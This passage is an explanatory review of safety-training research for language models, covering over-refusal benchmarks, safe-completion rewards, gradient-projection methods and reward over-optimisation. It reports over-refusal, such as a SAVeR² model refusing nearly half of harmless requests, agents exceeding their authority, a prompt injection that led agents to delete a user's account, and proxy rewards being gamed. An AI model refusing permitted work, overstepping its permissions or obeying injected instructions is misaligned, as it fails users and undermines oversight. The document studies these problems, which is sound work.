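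### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest includes harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. It also includes unsafe requests, so a model can't do well just by answering everything. OR-Bench is much larger, with about 80,000 prompts, including a harder subset of about 1,000. Language models produced the prompts by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones. Language models also checked that the results were harmless, so some of the labels may be wrong.

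XSTest can still distinguish between small research models, as it did in the 2026 comparison of SafeDPO with other methods. But it has only 250 harmless requests, so each refusal changes the score by 0.4 percentage points, and the test is too small to compare models that refuse only a few requests in a thousand.

### From judging the request to judging the answer

OpenAI has changed how it teaches models what to refuse. Deliberative alignment, which it used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI adds the relevant policy to a prompt, has a reasoning model consult it and respond, and uses another model to discard unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the model to give the same reasoning and answer without seeing the policy,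 so the model has to learn what the policy contains. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

OpenAI reported in 2024 that deliberative alignment reduced over-refusal and made its models harder to jailbreak. But whether o3 refused still depended heavily on wording. It gave full specifications when a prompt asked in technical terms for the wiring and current needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused when another prompt asked for the same details more bluntly.

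Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, developed safe-completions to address this problem, and OpenAI used the method for GPT-5. The first stage resembles deliberative alignment, but the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The main change is in the reward for reinforcement learning:

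reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a minor one. A response can score well on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's goals. The table applies the formula to the pyrotechnics request, using invented scores.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
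| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full specifications | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A bare refusal now receives almost no reward. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within the policy, but the formula doesn't set a strict limit on harm. In this example, the answer with slightly too much detail scores higher than the fully compliant refusal.

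The reward also never falls below zero, so a harmful answer scores only slightly worse than a useless refusal. Suppose the reward model gives the full specifications a safety score of 1 whenever it misses the danger in them. Their expected reward would then exceed that of the bare refusal even if the model detected the danger 85% of the time, but it would fall below that of the refusal with alternatives once the detection rate passed 40%. The method's safety therefore depends partly on how highly the reward model scores good alternatives.

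### Did safe-completions reduce over-refusal?

OpenAI tested safe-completions by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with safe-completions and one with refusal training. The versions were meant to be otherwise identical. A reasoning model graded their responses to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completions version was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts.

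The graders rated helpfulness from 1 to 4, counting only safe responses. The gain was more than a point on malicious prompts but small on harmless and dual-use ones. A bare refusal gets 1 on this scale, while a refusal that offers suitable alternatives can get 3, so much of the improvement comes from better refusals. The evidence that the model refused fewer harmless requests is weaker. Leaving out unsafe responses also complicates the comparison, because a model that answers a dual-use prompt too fully gets no credit for being helpful.

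Human reviewers compared the two models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%.

OpenAI also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But the two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completions may explain only part of the gap.

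OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behaviour from refusing prompts that seek advice on wrongdoing to limiting responses that would make harm materially easier. The new policy allows a general overview of how car thieves work, for example. If the refusal-trained model in the controlled test had learned the old policy, some of the gain in helpfulness would come from the new rules rather than the new reward.

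Safe-completions give some legitimate users less help. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications for the pyrotechnics request and instead suggested consulting relevant standards, manufacturers' data and a licensed professional. A professional preparing a fireworks display would have got more help from o3. *ALTSTEER*, a 2026 method that steers a model towards constructive responses, also tries to make refusals more useful without changing which requests the model refuses, so it wouldn't help someone whose request should have been answered in full.

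### Balancing both aims without a reward model

Engineers can also build the balance into DPO-style training. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, start with pairs of responses that people have ranked for helpfulness, plus a label marking each response safe or unsafe. Their method, BFPO, turns these labels into a target for each pair:

target = 1.5 × (more helpful response is safe) − 0.5 × (less helpful response is safe) − 0.5

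Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

A positive target trains the policy to favour the more helpful response more than the reference model does, and a negative target trains it to favour the less helpful one. Helpfulness therefore counts in a response's favour only if the response is safe. If both responses are unsafe, the less helpful one is better, since instructions for causing harm are worse when they are useful.

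Zhang and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a particular reward. With the settings above, their equations give:

reward = (safety + average safety − 1) × (helpfulness + 0.5)

Like OpenAI's formula, this one multiplies safety by helpfulness, but its scores can be negative. Suppose half the policy's responses to a prompt are safe. A safe response with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.7, and a safe refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 scores 0.3. An unsafe response with a helpfulness of 0.9 scores −0.7, well below the refusal.

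The team trained the open model Mistral-7B with several methods. Helpfulness below is the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary instructions. Harmlessness is how often the model responds harmlessly to prompts designed to draw out harmful text.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 11.0% | 62.9% |
| DPO, safety data only | 4.3% | 96.9% |
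| DPO, both datasets | 14.7% | 39.7% |
| IPO, both datasets | 13.2% | 89.8% |
| BFPO, both datasets | 13.3% | 95.2% |

BFPO was nearly as harmless as DPO trained on safety data alone, and its win rate was about three times as high. Its advantage over IPO, a variant of DPO, was much smaller. Raising the constant at the end of the target formula from 0.5 to 0.9 increased harmlessness by only 1.4 points but cut the win rate from 13.3% to 7.2%.

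BFPO doesn't train a reward model, but it still needs safety labels. In a second experiment, the team trained an existing chat model to be safer. They used a classifier to label responses for safety and another model to rank them by helpfulness, so learned judgements still shaped the training. Neither experiment measured over-refusal. A model could keep its AlpacaEval score and still refuse harmless questions about medicines or computer security.

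### Refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards

AI companies publish some over-refusal results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Claude Opus 4.5: Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusals mostly concerned areas such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the 2026 model refused 0.04% of harmless requests "with rich context".

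Opus 4.5 refused more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5, but the difference is only 18 requests in 10,000. It is hard to tell whether Opus 4.6 is a real improvement, because the added context may have made the requests easier to recognise as harmless.

For more recent models, Anthropic's summaries describe over-refusal in words. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". It also says the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Opus 5 did.

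The results for agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, show a clearer trade-off. Of the models that Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often. In Anthropic's security tests of its programming tool, Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more often. Both patterns could result from a change in how readily the model refuses, without any improvement in telling harmless requests from malicious ones.

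Readers can use these results to compare two models on the same requests under the same conditions, but not to rank Claude against another company's models, whose tests may be easier or harder. The results also can't show whether a safety reward caused a change, since new models differ from older ones in much more than their reward.

Safeguards outside the model may also block harmless requests. Anthropic says that the classifiers protecting Claude Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85% less often than Fable's. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its extra production safeguards, so those results don't fully reflect what a customer would experience.

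### Refusal is a poor measure of an agent's safety

Over-refusal can do more harm in an agent, because one refusal may stop a long task. If a model wrongly refused 0.23% of steps, about 11% of 50-step tasks would include at least one refusal. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) cite a much worse case from their earlier work on models trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. These models failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model.

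Li and Zhao mainly object that a refuse-or-comply score ignores how an agent does its work. Suppose a user asks two agents to delete old files from one folder. The first uses a tool that can reach only that folder, and the second uses a tool with access to the whole account. Both complied with a harmless request, so they get the same score, but the second exceeded its authority. Li and Zhao propose measuring separately whether an agent completed the task, stayed within its authority and resisted instructions from attackers.

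This objection is sound, and a low refusal rate can't settle whether an agent is safe. In another study by the same group, even frontier models without special defence training stayed within the minimum necessary authority on fewer than 15% of requests. But all the evidence comes from the group's own earlier papers, so independent tests would make it more convincing.

They also claim, more strongly, that no training on inputs and outputs can teach a model to act safely, because the user's intent and the agent's authority are missing from the model's input. Part of this is true by definition. If two users send identical requests but have granted different permissions, a model that can't see the permissions can't tell the users apart. But it could still learn to use the narrowest tool that does the job, which would respect both users' limits, though it might sometimes do less than a user had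 allowed.

Developers can also put the permissions in the input. If the prompt states that the agent may change files in only one folder, the model has the information to check whether an action is allowed. Training could then reward it for staying within its permissions. The model might still make mistakes, especially with unfamiliar permissions, but not because it lacked information about its limits.

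Li and Zhao's opening example also counts against their claim. An injected instruction told an agent to delete a user's account as part of a supposed test. The original model refused, but the model trained to resist injection carried out such attacks 78% of the time, which is good evidence that safety training can backfire. However, the original model had learned to refuse without an outside check, so training can evidently teach at least some of the right behaviour.

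*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) offers weaker evidence for the same view. In Anthropic's simulated tests, Opus 5.5 was much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it had been given. Anthropic doesn't attribute this to a particular training method, so the result is consistent with the idea that models can learn restraint but doesn't establish it. A direct test would train models with and without written permissions in their prompts, then give both groups new tasks with unfamiliar limits. No independent test of Li and Zhao's claim appears to have been published by October 2026.

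Li and Zhao's practical recommendation doesn't depend on the stronger claim. They want software outside the model to check each action against the agent's permissions, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. Anthropic uses a similar safeguard, a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A classifier can misjudge an action, though, whereas a fixed rule against deleting accounts applies however persuasive the request is. Fixed rules require someone to write the permissions, which Li and Zhao acknowledge is an unsolved problem for open-ended tasks. They also can't catch harm within those permissions, such as a scam sent by an agent that is allowed to send email.

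## Can safety training be kept away from what carries capability?

Weight averaging and KL penalties protect a model's skills by shrinking the whole change that training makes, including the part that improves safety. Several newer methods instead measure which weight changes would disturb the model's other skills, then use gradient projection to remove only those changes from each safety update. In Young's theory, improving safety has to reduce capability only when the directions that improve each are exactly opposite, so some useful part of the update should nearly always remain.

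### What one safety step costs

Training lowers a loss by moving the weights a small distance against its gradient, the list of numbers that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss, g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss and η the learning rate. A safety step moves the weights by −η × g_s. For a small step, the change in any other loss is approximately the inner product of that loss's gradient with the movement (multiply matching entries and add the results). The reasoning loss therefore rises by:

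cost to reasoning ≈ −η × ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

*SAVeR²* derives this formula by comparing an update that trains both safety and reasoning with one that trains only reasoning. The reasoning part is the same in both, so it cancels.

Suppose the safety gradient is (3, −1) and the reasoning gradient is (0, 2). Their inner product is 3 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the safety step raises the reasoning loss by about 0.02. The correction is the smallest change to the safety gradient that removes this cost:

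corrected g_s = g_s − (min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²) × g_r

Here ‖g_r‖², the squared length of the reasoning gradient, is 4. The correction adds half of (0, 2) to (3, −1), giving (3, 0). This vector has an inner product of zero with the reasoning gradient, so to a first approximation the step no longer affects reasoning.

The correction also slows safety training. The corrected step lowers the safety loss by about 9η, instead of 10η for the original step. If the safety gradient had been (1, −3), the correction would have left (1, 0), and the reduction would have fallen from 10η to η. If the two gradients had pointed in opposite directions, the correction would have removed the safety step entirely.

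When the inner product is positive, as with a safety gradient of (3, 1), the step also improves reasoning, and the formula leaves the step unchanged.

### Protecting skills through two stages of training

Sun and colleagues use projection on models that go through supervised fine-tuning on safety data and then DPO. They treat this as a case of continual learning, the problem of learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. This case is harder than usual because both the data and the loss change between stages.

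The method, OGPSA, starts with 200 examples from a helpfulness dataset and 200 from one about truthfulness. It computes one gradient for each set, then removes the part of every safety gradient that lies in the plane defined by those two. Unlike the formula in *SAVeR²*, it removes this part even when it would help the protected skills, so (3, 1) would also become (3, 0). The gradients change as the weights change during training, so OGPSA recomputes the plane every 30 steps in fine-tuning and every 5 in DPO.

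The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model after both stages. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and StrongREJECT measures safety on harmful requests. LoRA trains a small set of added weights.

| Training | IFEval | SimpleQA | MMLU | StrongREJECT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3 | 3.3 | 73.5 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 51.9 | 0.5 | 72.1 | 95.5 |
| The same with LoRA | 29.4 | 0.0 | 64.8 | 100.0 |
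| The same with OGPSA | 64.0 | 3.0 | 70.6 | 97.1 |

The paper's most convincing result is that OGPSA reduced the loss in instruction following. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut the IFEval loss from 24 points to about 10. But the Qwen model's MMLU score fell further with OGPSA than without it, and the Llama model was less safe on WildChat, one of the four safety tests, where it scored 45.8 with OGPSA and 59.4 without.

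Sun and colleagues summarise the trade-off as an average gain over ten tests, which rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. The scores in the paper reproduce the Qwen figures if each test's gain is measured as a percentage change from the starting model, so a test with very low scores can dominate the average. Qwen's rise from 0.5 to 3.0 on SimpleQA accounts for about 86% of the improvement in its average. Without SimpleQA, Llama's average would be lower with OGPSA than without it. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average alongside the individual scores.

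The OGPSA ablations show how much the protection depends on the reference data. In a DPO-only run, the Qwen model scored 1.57 on SimpleQA without projection and 1.94 when OGPSA protected only helpfulness. Protecting only truthfulness raised the score to 3.17 but left the model weaker at following instructions than protecting both skills did. Users therefore have to know in advance which skills matter and have examples of them.

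Refreshing the plane also matters. When the team computed it only once, the SimpleQA score fell to 1.50, no better than with no projection. Refreshing takes time, and supervised fine-tuning took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took longer still, at 4 hours 5 minutes.

### Keeping a layer's outputs the same

A different approach protects activations instead of gradients. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, developed a method called NSPO for reinforcement learning with GRPO. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input, a list of numbers, by a weight matrix W. NSPO looks for changes to W that leave the results for ordinary inputs as they were:

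1. Run 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, maths and code through the original model, and record every input to each layer as a column of a matrix K.
2. Multiply K by its own transpose. The result, a kind of covariance matrix, shows how strongly the recorded inputs use each direction. It is much smaller than K, which has one column for every token.
3. Find the directions that the inputs hardly use, taking those with an eigenvalue below 0.0005. Together they form the near-null space.
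4. During safety training, keep only the part of each gradient that lies in this space.

If an update Δ lies entirely in directions that the inputs never use, then ΔK = 0, and:

(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

Suppose a layer takes in two numbers, and the general examples produce only the inputs (1, 0) and (2, 0), which never use the second direction. A safety gradient of (3, −1) for one row of W then becomes (0, −1), so the step doesn't change the layer's output for either input. It would still change the output for a harmful request that produces the input (1, 1). The method works to the extent that harmful requests use directions that ordinary ones don't.

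For the recorded inputs, this guarantee is stronger than the one behind OGPSA because it holds for a step of any size, provided the inputs have no component in the directions that change. Real activations rarely meet this condition exactly, and the threshold of 0.0005 allows changes in directions where the examples have small components, so small errors can still build up.

NSPO also drops the KL penalty. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty works against safety training because it pulls the policy back towards a less safe reference model. In their ablation, GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged their general skills. Adding the penalty preserved those skills but lost much of the safety. NSPO did well on both. The comparison would be more convincing with several penalty strengths, and the strength they used is unclear because the main text gives a coefficient of 0.1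 and the appendix gives 0.001.

### NSPO on fourteen benchmarks

The team trained two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, using rewards from the safety classifier Llama Guard 4. The first seven rows of the table give attack success rates, where lower is better, and higher is better in the other seven.

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
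| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 1.36 | 0.06 | 1.28 | 0.29 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.29 | 2.23 | 2.95 | 0.52 |
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.89 | 0.12 | 3.26 | 0.11 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
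| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

Both models became safer on every test and kept nearly all their measured skills. The largest loss in mathematics was 0.7 points, for Llama on OlympiadBench, where its score was already low. The largest loss in code was 0.02 points. The largest loss overall was in instruction following, where Llama dropped 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% given in the paper's text.

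In the same comparison that found Safe RLHF made Llama less safe, MoCAN barely changed Llama's general skills, but 36% of SORRY-Bench attacks succeeded after training, compared with 34% before. BFPO, which also trained on general data, beat NSPO on six of the seven capability tests for Llama, but 4.2% of HarmBench attacks succeeded after BFPO training, compared with 0.2% after NSPO.

None of the fourteen benchmarks measures over-refusal, and NSPO does little to prevent it. Llama Guard rewards safe responses, with no separate score for helpfulness, so a needless refusal can receive the same reward as a useful answer. The projection protects the inputs that maths, code and common-sense questions produce. A harmless question about poisons might produce inputs much closer to those of a harmful request, and nothing in the method stops the model from learning to refuse both.

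The choice of reference data mattered surprisingly little. Niu and colleagues built the projection from code, maths or general questions alone, or from a mixture, and concluded that the mixture preserves skills best. For Qwen, however, the average over the seven capability tests was 59.34 with the mixture, 59.33 with maths or general questions, and 59.17 with code. A projection built from code even gave a slightly higher GSM8K score than one built from maths (83.2% against 82.9%). Perhaps the three kinds of text use mostly the same directions, which would help anyone who can't list every skill in advance. But this conflicts with what Sun and colleagues found for gradients, and neither team tested skills as far from its reference data as, for example, translation into a rare language.

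Using more reference examples restricts safety training more. As the sample grew from 512 examples to 2,048, Qwen's average capability score rose by about half a point, but its attack success rate on ALERT also rose, from 0.56% to 1.21%. Raising the eigenvalue threshold has the opposite effect because it lets safety training use more directions. Adjusting the projection therefore still trades safety against capability, though the losses in these experiments were small.

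The method also adds little training time. On Llama, a training step took 85 seconds, compared with 81 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 108 with one.

### Are low-rank updates enough?

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes a simpler method that needs no reference data. It uses the setup from Huang and colleagues' *Safety Tax*, in which reasoning models imitate refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning in this setup produced weight changes of relatively high rank, meaning they spread over many independent directions. The paper conjectures that most of these changes are unnecessary for safety and interfere with weights that reasoning depends on.

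LoRA prevents such widespread changes by freezing the original matrix W and adding a product of two thin ones:

new weights = W + (α / r) × B × A

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank r of 8, B and A together contain about 65,500, and the update can use at most 8 independent directions. The constant α scales the update.

LoRA limits how many directions change but not which ones. In the earlier example, every general input lay along the first direction, and a rank-1 update could change exactly that direction. LoRA may still work well if safety needs only a few directions and training tends to find ones that don't harm capability. That is plausible for refusal, a fairly simple behaviour, but it has to be tested.

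In Sun and colleagues' two-stage experiment, LoRA preserved skills worse than full training. With LoRA, the Qwen model lost more than half its IFEval score and the Llama model lost three-quarters. Both LoRA models also became extremely safe as measured by StrongREJECT, so they may simply have been trained harder. LoRA needs its own learning rate, and a poor choice could explain much of the damage. The results show that a low-rank update can severely damage a model's skills, but they don't refute the claim about reasoning models, because these were ordinary chat models.

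### What the proofs leave out

The proofs for projection simplify training. The calculation behind OGPSA and *SAVeR²* is first-order, which means it treats each loss as a flat slope, but real losses curve. A reasoning loss with a gradient of (0, 2) might still rise a short distance along the first direction, and the "free" step along (3, 0) would then increase it by a small amount proportional to η². *SAVeR²* proves that the total damage to reasoning over the whole of training can't exceed a sum of such terms. But the bound depends on how sharply the reasoning loss curves, which the paper doesn't measure, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether reasoning will drop by 0.1 points or 10.

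Another gap is that the proofs for NSPO and *SAVeR²* rely on the weights moving exactly along the projected gradient. Engineers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each number in the gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose the projected gradient is (1, 1) and the reasoning gradient is (−1, 1). Their inner product is zero, as intended. If Adam halves the second number of the projected gradient, the step follows (1, 0.5) and the inner product becomes −0.5, so the step conflicts with the reasoning gradient again. Projecting the final step instead of the gradient would avoid this.

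The safety proofs are also weaker than they may sound. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety loss worse, but a step of zero would also satisfy the theorem. Projection leaves a step close to zero when safety and capability conflict strongly, and the model then keeps its skills because it has hardly learned to be safe.

### Four rewards and a supply of reasoning problems

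*SAVeR²* combines projection with several other changes, and its team tested the result on DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Training starts with a short round of imitation on 100 prompts, which teaches the model to assess a request before answering. GRPO then uses four rewards for harmful prompts:

- Safety reasoning: the chain of thought identifies the risks without exploring how to cause harm.
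- Non-maliciousness: neither the reasoning nor the answer contains harmful material.
- Consistency: the answer follows from the reasoning, so the model can't decide to refuse and then comply.
- Usefulness: a refusal comes with constructive advice.

The four count equally by default. GPT-4o grades with the help of notes on each prompt that another language model wrote in advance. These notes reduced the grader's average error, measured against human scores, from 0.16 to 0.10 on a scale of 0 to 1. The team calls these rewards "verifiable" in the looser sense that includes grading by a model.

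Training mixes the harmful prompts with problems in maths, code and other subjects. A program checks the maths answers and runs the code. The team selects prompts of moderate difficulty for each model, since a prompt that the model always gets right provides no signal. Training failed to converge with randomly chosen prompts.

The team then removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version. In the table, WildJailbreak measures resistance to jailbreaks, and BSA is a combined score for the safety of the reasoning and the answer.

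| Version | WildJailbreak | BSA | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 53.2 | 31.7 | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| Full method | 98.4 | 78.0 | 93.1 | 33.7 |
| No safety-reasoning reward | 89.6 | 52.1 | 92.2 | 34.9 |
| No non-maliciousness reward | 66.4 | 46.1 | 90.6 | 34.3 |
| No consistency reward | 93.2 | 47.9 | 91.8 | 30.1 |
| No reasoning problems | 99.2 | 61.9 | 90.6 | 30.1 |
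| No projection | 97.2 | 68.7 | 90.6 | 32.5 |

The separate rewards clearly improved safety, and the one for non-maliciousness mattered most. The evidence for projection is weaker. It added 2.5 points on MATH500 but only 1.2 on LiveCodeBench, or two of its 166 problems. Training on reasoning problems added six. Removing projection also lowered the BSA score by 9 points, although the theory gives no reason to expect projection to make a model safer. Training runs could differ by that much, and the table has no error estimates.

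A detail of the algorithm may explain why projection added so little. To avoid weakening the safety update too much, *SAVeR²* protects only the reasoning problems in each batch that conflict least with safety, which leaves out the ones that most need protection. Suppose one problem has a gradient of (0, 2) and another has (1, 0), while the safety gradient is (3, −1). The method keeps only the second problem, finds no conflict with it, and leaves the safety gradient unchanged. Performance on the first problem then drops as much as it would without projection.

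### Does SAVeR² eliminate the safety tax?

The capability scores don't support the abstract's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax". In the table below, reasoning safety is the share of BSA prompts on which the chain of thought itself passed. Capability is the average of five tests, except for the largest model, for which the team reports only MMLU.

| Parameters | Reasoning safety | Capability | Largest loss |
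| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 11.0% → 30.6% | 45.9 → 47.4 | MATH500, 2.0 points |
| 7 billion | 24.6% → 77.9% | 65.5 → 64.8 | LiveCodeBench, 6.0 points |
| 14 billion | 38.4% → 76.3% | 73.4 → 73.8 | MMLU, 3.1 points |
| 671 billion | 38.0% → 73.0% | 86.6 → 85.3 | MMLU, 1.3 points |

Every model's score fell on at least one test. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since the 6-point drop on LiveCodeBench is only ten problems. The two drops on MMLU are less likely to be due to chance if the team used the full test of about 14,000 questions. The gains could also be due to chance, as the 14-billion-parameter model's improvement on AIME, from 66.7% to 70.0%, is a single problem.

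There is good evidence that *SAVeR²* considerably reduces the loss of capability from safety training. At 7 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward lowered average capability by 3.8 points, while *SAVeR²* lowered it by 0.7 and made the model much safer. On two tests of professional work, GDPval and ProfBench, scores fell by less than half a point. The method is also one of very few with any results at 671 billion parameters, but the only capability test at that size was of knowledge, so the effect on maths and programming is unknown.

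Even an unchanged average wouldn't prove that safety training didn't reduce capability, because practice on maths and code may have raised the scores while safety training lowered them. The formula at the start compares joint training with training on reasoning alone, but the experiments don't include a model trained on reasoning alone.

*SAVeR²* training also increased over-refusal. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.7% of harmless requests on three tests. After training without harmless examples, it refused 47.7%. Adding harmless prompts, with rewards for recognising and answering them, reduced this to 22.3%, still nearly five times the original rate. The safety scores in the main results match those of the version trained without harmless examples, so the model with almost no loss in capability was apparently the one that refused nearly half of these harmless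 requests. The paper gives no maths or programming scores for the version that refused fewer.

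## Does a safety reward hold up as training goes on?

Most experiments so far compare a model before and after safety training. A reinforcement learning run can have thousands of steps in between, and a policy that is safe and useful at step 500 may be neither at step 5,000. Sometimes the reward score suddenly drops, which engineers will notice. Over-optimisation is harder to spot, because the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls.

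### A true score and a learned copy

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because people would have to judge new responses throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold scorer", and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold scorer.

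They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was PPO. In both cases, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence. These curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

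Roughly, a measures the benefit of optimising and b measures the damage from over-optimising. The table uses the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and two invented values of b.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward, b = 0.1 | Gold reward, b = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.10 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.10 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

With b at 0.1, the gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. By the time d reaches 10, the policy is no better than when it started. Halving b doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. (The numbers only illustrate the shape of the curve, since best-of-n would need about 200 billion responses to reach a d of 5.)

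In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold reward falls. If the errors vary as much as the gold reward does, a 2-point gain on the proxy still raises the gold reward by about 1 point. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike any the proxy saw in training. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

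The KL penalty did less to prevent this than its usual justification suggests. In the PPO runs, the gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, however strong the penalty was. A stronger penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much like ending the run sooner. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings. They also found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so comparing algorithms at equal divergence can be misleading.

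Overoptimization also occurs in methods without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold scorer.

### More data or fresh data?

The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as:

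√(the smaller of log M and K)

The reasoning treats optimisation as picking the best from a set of candidates. If quality follows a bell curve, the best candidate improves very slowly as the set grows, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses. Letting the policy move further than log M supports brings no more real gain and risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gold reward closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxies, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm. According to the theory, using 500 times as much data, the full range tested here, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing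 responses, but didn't train a policy. PPO uses more divergence than these methods, so an engineer can't use the rule directly to decide how far a PPO run should go.

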